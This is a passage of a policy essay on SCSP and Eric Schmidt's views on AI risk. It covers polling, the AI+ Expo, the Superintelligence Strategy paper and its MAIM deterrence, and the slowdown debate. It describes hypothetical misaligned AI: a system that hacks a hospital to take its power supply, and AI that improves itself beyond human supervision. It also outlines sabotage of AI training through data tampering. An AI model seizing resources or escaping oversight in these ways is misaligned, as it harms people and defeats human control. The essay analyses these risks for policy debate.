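A separate poll makes it less likely that SCSP's questions produced the result. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 70% of Americans called themselves knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. That second share was 40% in 2023, so opinion on AI's harm is back near its earlier level after two better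 years.

Young adults' views worsened the most. Among those aged 18 to 29, 47% now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, and only 20% trust businesses to use it responsibly. Gallup cites other research in which young people became more negative about AI even as they adopted it. Jobs are a large part of the worry. Among all adults, 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years.

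### The AI+ Expo

SCSP's annual AI+ Expo in Washington brings together officials, companies and researchers. The first, in May 2024, was called the AI Expo for National Competitiveness. SCSP held others in June 2025 and May 2026, and plans a two-day event for May 2027. Companies and government agencies have stands, and there is a programme of talks, where Schmidt has spoken about Chinese AI. Entry has been free, so registrations are a poor guide to attendance.

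Most of the criticism has been about military AI. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, was the lead sponsor of the 2024 expo. Caroline Haskins wrote a hostile account of the event for the Guardian, describing a hall full of stands for the American military and its contractors. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, dismissed campus protests over the war in Gaza and said that people like him were the real peace activists.

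A year later Haskins reported in WIRED that a Palantir employee had threatened to call the police on one of the magazine's journalists, who was watching demonstrations at the company's stand. One of several other reporters at the event said security staff had removed them from the hall, though they later got back in. This is hard to reconcile with SCSP's presentation of the Expo as a public event.

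The public is also more cautious about military AI than the exhibitors are. Gallup's 2025 survey found that support for the American military developing AI-enabled weapons depended on other countries developing them first. Defence companies can answer that China and Russia are already doing so. Many respondents also thought AI could improve threat detection, intelligence analysis and the safety of military operations, and much of what defence companies sell is for those purposes.

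Sponsors and exhibitors at the Expo can meet officials who might buy or regulate their products, and companies evidently think this access is worth paying for. It is much harder to show that the Expo changes what the government does, because an official may come to look at products the department already planned to buy, or to announce a decision that the White House made weeks before.

The Expo has left no good evidence of influence, such as an official crediting it with a decision or a law closely following a proposal made there. By contrast, Senator Bennet said that his amendments drew on NSCAI's recommendations.

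SCSP's commission on quantum technology, announced in March 2026, is a more direct route into Congress. According to SCSP, Bajraktari chairs it with two serving senators, Republican Todd Young and Democrat Ben Ray Luján, and its fourteen members are to develop a national strategy. If either senator later puts parts of that strategy into a bill, outsiders will be able to compare the two texts.

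## What Schmidt, Bajraktari and SCSP say about the dangers of AI

Schmidt has warned about AI escaping human control more often, and in much stronger terms, than SCSP, which he founded. SCSP has mostly treated the dangers as a matter for those who regulate particular uses of AI. Bajraktari's personal views are harder to establish, because he usually writes about AI policy as SCSP's chief executive. Schmidt gave one of his best-known warnings at an SCSP event and set out others in a paper he wrote with people outside SCSP, so readers can easily credit SCSP with positions it has not taken.

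### Schmidt's warnings since 2016

Roberts reported in *Google’s Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs* (2016) that Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed fears of computers running amok as the stuff of films. Schmidt was speaking at Columbia University in March 2016, just after a Google system had beaten the world's top player of the board game Go. He said that teams of people had spent two years programming the system, and argued that AI could solve problems only after humans had done the hard work of defining them. Because his confidence was based on what AI could not yet do, he could later change his mind without contradicting himself.

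By December 2024, Schmidt had changed his position. He told ABC News that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round speeds up the next. He wanted someone to be ready to shut such a system down, and said that technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions.

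Schmidt illustrated the danger in a talk at Harvard, which Nikola, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, partly transcribed. He imagined someone telling a computer to learn everything it could. The computer eventually learns that it needs electricity, decides it needs more, and hacks into a hospital to take the hospital's supply. Schmidt said most people in the industry who had thought about this expected a very serious regulatory response once recursive self-improvement began, and that this made sense to him.

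Schmidt's most quoted warning came at an SCSP event, where he said that computers were now improving themselves and "don't have to listen to us anymore", according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*. The talk dates from about 11 April 2025. *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, a collection of his remarks, credits what appears to be the same talk to SCSP and dates it 11-04-2025. That could also mean 4 November, but The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) places his argument in April.

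Schmidt's warning was more alarming than his evidence for it. He said that computers were generating 10 to 20% of the code in the research programmes of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he called this recursive self-improvement. But a company can use a lot of AI-written code while its engineers still decide what to build. City AM also quoted him as saying that scientists were in charge and AI was helping them, and that this was the right order.

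In December 2025 Schmidt said at the Harvard Kennedy School that recursive self-improvement was "not true today". By then he was using the term to mean a system that learns without anyone telling it to, and he expected such a system within four years. He said that someone would eventually have to declare that development had gone too far, but that people had not agreed where that point was.

In a March 2026 interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt discussed what he calls the San Francisco consensus. This is the belief that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, will soon lead to recursive self-improvement, and that superintelligence will arrive within two or three years. Schmidt tends to present it as a view held in the industry, and it isn't always clear how much of it he shares. Seven months earlier, he and Selina Xu had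 written that they were unsure how soon superhuman AI would come.

His latest reported remarks go further. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) reproduces a post on X from 29 November that quotes Schmidt as calling the pace of recursive self-improvement "so shocking, I can't keep up with it" and saying that it was happening that month. Mark gives no venue or date for the remarks, so they are weaker evidence than the interviews. If the quotation is accurate, AI has reached the point at which Schmidt wanted people to consider unplugging it, though the quoted lines do not repeat that advice.

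Schmidt draws a clearer line on nuclear weapons, which he thinks only humans must decide to use. NSCAI, which he chaired, recommended in 2021 that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise a nuclear strike, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. This rule is easier to apply than one about self-improvement, because a government knows who has the authority to launch. It doesn't settle how far a president should trust an AI system's warning of incoming missiles.

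Schmidt probably believes what he says about the dangers. He has repeated the warning for years to very different audiences, and it does not obviously serve his interests. Fortune's *Eric Schmidt* page carries an October 2026 headline about his $20 billion windfall from Anthropic, and an investor who only wanted to promote AI companies would be unlikely to suggest unplugging their products. What he wants governments to do is much less clear. In these remarks he does not say what test would show that a system had started to improve itself, who could order a company to turn it off, or whether American companies should stop if Chinese ones carried on.

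### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Schmidt went into more detail in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper, which first appeared in March 2025, is not an SCSP report, and Bajraktari did not co-write it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI which surpasses humans in nearly every domain would be the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb, and that governments should plan for it in a similar way.

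They describe three ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armed forces could hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Somebody could deliberately release a capable system without safeguards. Or AI could take over AI research and improve faster than people can supervise it.

To illustrate this last danger, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Together the copies would do the work of a million people, although chip shortages would probably slow them down. Even a tenfold speed-up in research would fit a decade of progress into a year. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start such a process at full speed with today's safeguards.

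Their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is meant to stop rival states from racing to superintelligence. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track where each chip went, and require software that reports which country the chip is in. Companies would guard the trained parameters of their most capable models against theft and build in safeguards against misuse.

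Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals on competitiveness cover much of what SCSP recommends. They want the United States to build military drones, admit more foreign AI scientists, and make advanced chips at home, because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply. They also want legal duties for AI agents, including a duty not to lie. Like SCSP, they expect a country's strength to depend partly on how successfully it adopts AI.

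The nonproliferation part is harder to reconcile with SCSP's programme, which calls for many more American open-weight models. In 2016 Schmidt suggested that AI might favour defenders. Nine years later he and his co-authors argued that it often favours attackers, because a new pathogen can spread before anyone has a cure, and power and water companies can leave software unpatched for years. They therefore reject the view that American companies can safely keep publishing the weights of their most advanced models.

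In April 2025 Schmidt said that open-source models could threaten national security if nobody checked them, and in December he urged the government and nonprofits to fund more American open-source AI. These positions are compatible if someone tests models for dangerous abilities before release and developers withhold the weights of any that fail. Developers would then have to keep some of their best models closed, even if Chinese laboratories were giving away similar ones.

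### How MAIM is supposed to prevent a race

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose the United States tried to build superintelligence before China did. If American developers lost control of it, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If they kept control, the United States might use it to invent weapons that overcame China's nuclear deterrent, for example by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers. Either way, China would have a reason to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

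A worried state would begin by spying on the project. It could then sabotage it in secret, by getting insiders to tamper with the training data or hackers to degrade the training process. If this failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes would come next, although *Superintelligence Strategy* says these would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

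Defending against all this would be very difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction.

A government that expects sabotage has less reason to race, because it would be paying for a project that a rival would probably disable before completion. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major powers are already in this position, and that the threat of sabotage will deter them once they recognise it. The resulting standoff would delay superintelligence and give states time to agree on how to inspect one another's projects.

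The authors prefer this to two better-known proposals. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because no state could verify that the others had stopped. They also oppose a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had suggested. They think China could see the site from space and would have strong reason to attack it.

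### Objections to MAIM

For the threat to work, a rival has to notice the project, decide to act and succeed in stopping it. If each step had a 70% chance, given the one before, all three would happen only about a third of the time. A government might accept that risk for such a large prize. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI commentator thezvi questions every step.

Detection is fairly easy now, because companies train their largest models in enormous data centres and make little effort to hide them. A government could conceal the work or spread it over smaller sites if it accepted some loss of efficiency. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. They also suggest having AI systems carry out inspections and report violations without revealing secrets, though they call this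 speculative.

It would be harder to agree on what should trigger an attack. A nuclear test is a clear event, but AI research can become autonomous gradually. As thezvi points out, other states did not stop North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, even though that danger was much easier to recognise. The paper calls for governments to make clear in advance how they would respond, and to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary consumer services. It acknowledges that setting thresholds is a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clean or permanent solution.

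Schmidt's statements show how difficult this is. In April 2025 he said recursive self-improvement was happening, in December he said it was not, and by November 2026 he was apparently saying that it was. The paper defines its version more strictly, as fully autonomous AI research. But if one of its authors uses the related term so loosely in public, American and Chinese officials could easily disagree about it in a crisis.

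Sabotage could also lead to war. thezvi thinks that missile attacks on data centres would probably lead to full-scale war, while a successful cyberattack might delay a project by only a few months because developers keep backups and would strengthen their defences. To limit the risk of war, Schmidt and his co-authors recommend putting data centres far from cities, telling rivals the order of escalation, and improving cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles. They add that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps to hide sabotage.

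Hiding sabotage also makes it a poorer deterrent. A company that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault will fix the fault and continue, and its government will not realise it has been warned. An open attack is a clear warning but is more likely to provoke retaliation. The paper's proposals could reduce this problem, but I don't expect them to remove it.

MAIM also depends on both governments taking superintelligence seriously. Schmidt said at Harvard in December 2025 that China was good at putting AI into everyday products but had focused less on superintelligence. If so, its leaders may not be willing to risk a war over an American project. MAIM plausibly describes what frightened governments might do, but racing ahead in the belief that it will keep the peace would be dangerous.

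### SCSP's proposals and Bajraktari's position

SCSP's own proposals are closer to ordinary regulation. In June 2023 it published a memo on the government's authority to regulate AI. In November it published a framework with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to help regulators identify and concentrate on AI uses with highly consequential effects, whether beneficial or harmful. Including benefits also reminds regulators that blocking a valuable medical tool harms patients.

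This approach suits hospitals, banks and welfare offices, where a regulator can see what an AI system does and whom it affects. It is much less suited to Schmidt's main worry, recursive self-improvement, which would take place inside a developer's data centre, possibly before anyone had used the new system in a way regulators could assess. To catch it in time, officials would need access to models during development and the power to stop the work.

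SCSP came a little closer to this in *The Open Frontier*, which called for rules based partly on a model's capabilities. But the tests SCSP wanted to fund measure usefulness, and a dangerous model can pass them.

Neither SCSP nor Bajraktari appears to have taken a public position in 2026 on testing the most advanced models before release, on loss of control, or on the September call for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, made that call in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of several other large AI companies soon supported him.

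SCSP's silence about a slowdown is a significant gap, because slowing American laboratories could reduce the lead that SCSP wants to protect. But the silence does not show that SCSP opposes a slowdown. Bajraktari ran NSCAI's staff when it made its recommendation on nuclear weapons, and he ran SCSP when it published its framework, so he presumably supports both. Neither shows whether he shares Schmidt's fear that AI will stop obeying people.

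### Whether an American lead would make AI safer

The main argument for combining speed with caution is that if the United States is well ahead, its laboratories can stop to fix a dangerous model without letting China overtake them. On this view, SCSP's programme helps give them time to be cautious. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, also warns that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

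How cautious the United States can be depends on the size of its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Schmidt puts it at about six months. A lead of that size would allow a pause of six months at most, and only if the United States were willing to give up the whole lead.

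Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Even in this much more cautious plan, staying ahead has some value. Schmidt has also become more open to diplomacy. In October 2026 he said that AI competition between the two countries was not zero-sum and called for rational dialogue, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting such remarks, and its short summary does not say what he thought the two governments should agree on.

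The case against racing is that it makes people accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who fear defeat might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton set as the limit before the first atomic test. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

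Competition between companies creates similar pressure. Schmidt told Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager that a leading model takes about six months to build and two more to test, and is hopelessly out of date five months after its release, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026). On that timetable, a company that spends another two months on testing loses much of the period in which its model can compete. He also said that companies and states unable to adapt to the pace would be left behind.

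SCSP's recent emphasis on adoption is easier to reconcile with Schmidt's warnings than a race to build superintelligence would be. A hospital that starts using an existing model does not bring recursive self-improvement much closer, except by giving the developer revenue. But adoption carries its own risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how people could lose control through a series of sensible decisions to let AI do more, each made to avoid falling behind a competitor. To address that risk, SCSP would need to say which decisions people should keep making even when AI could make them faster.

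The conflict is greatest in Schmidt's argument that a lead in AI compounds. It compounds because the leader can use AI to improve AI, which is also how recursive self-improvement works. Since 2024, Schmidt has said that people should consider switching off systems that can improve themselves this way. A government could try to use AI to speed up research while keeping humans in charge of each step, but it would have to give up some of the speed that makes the lead grow. SCSP has not said how much speed it would be willing to lose.
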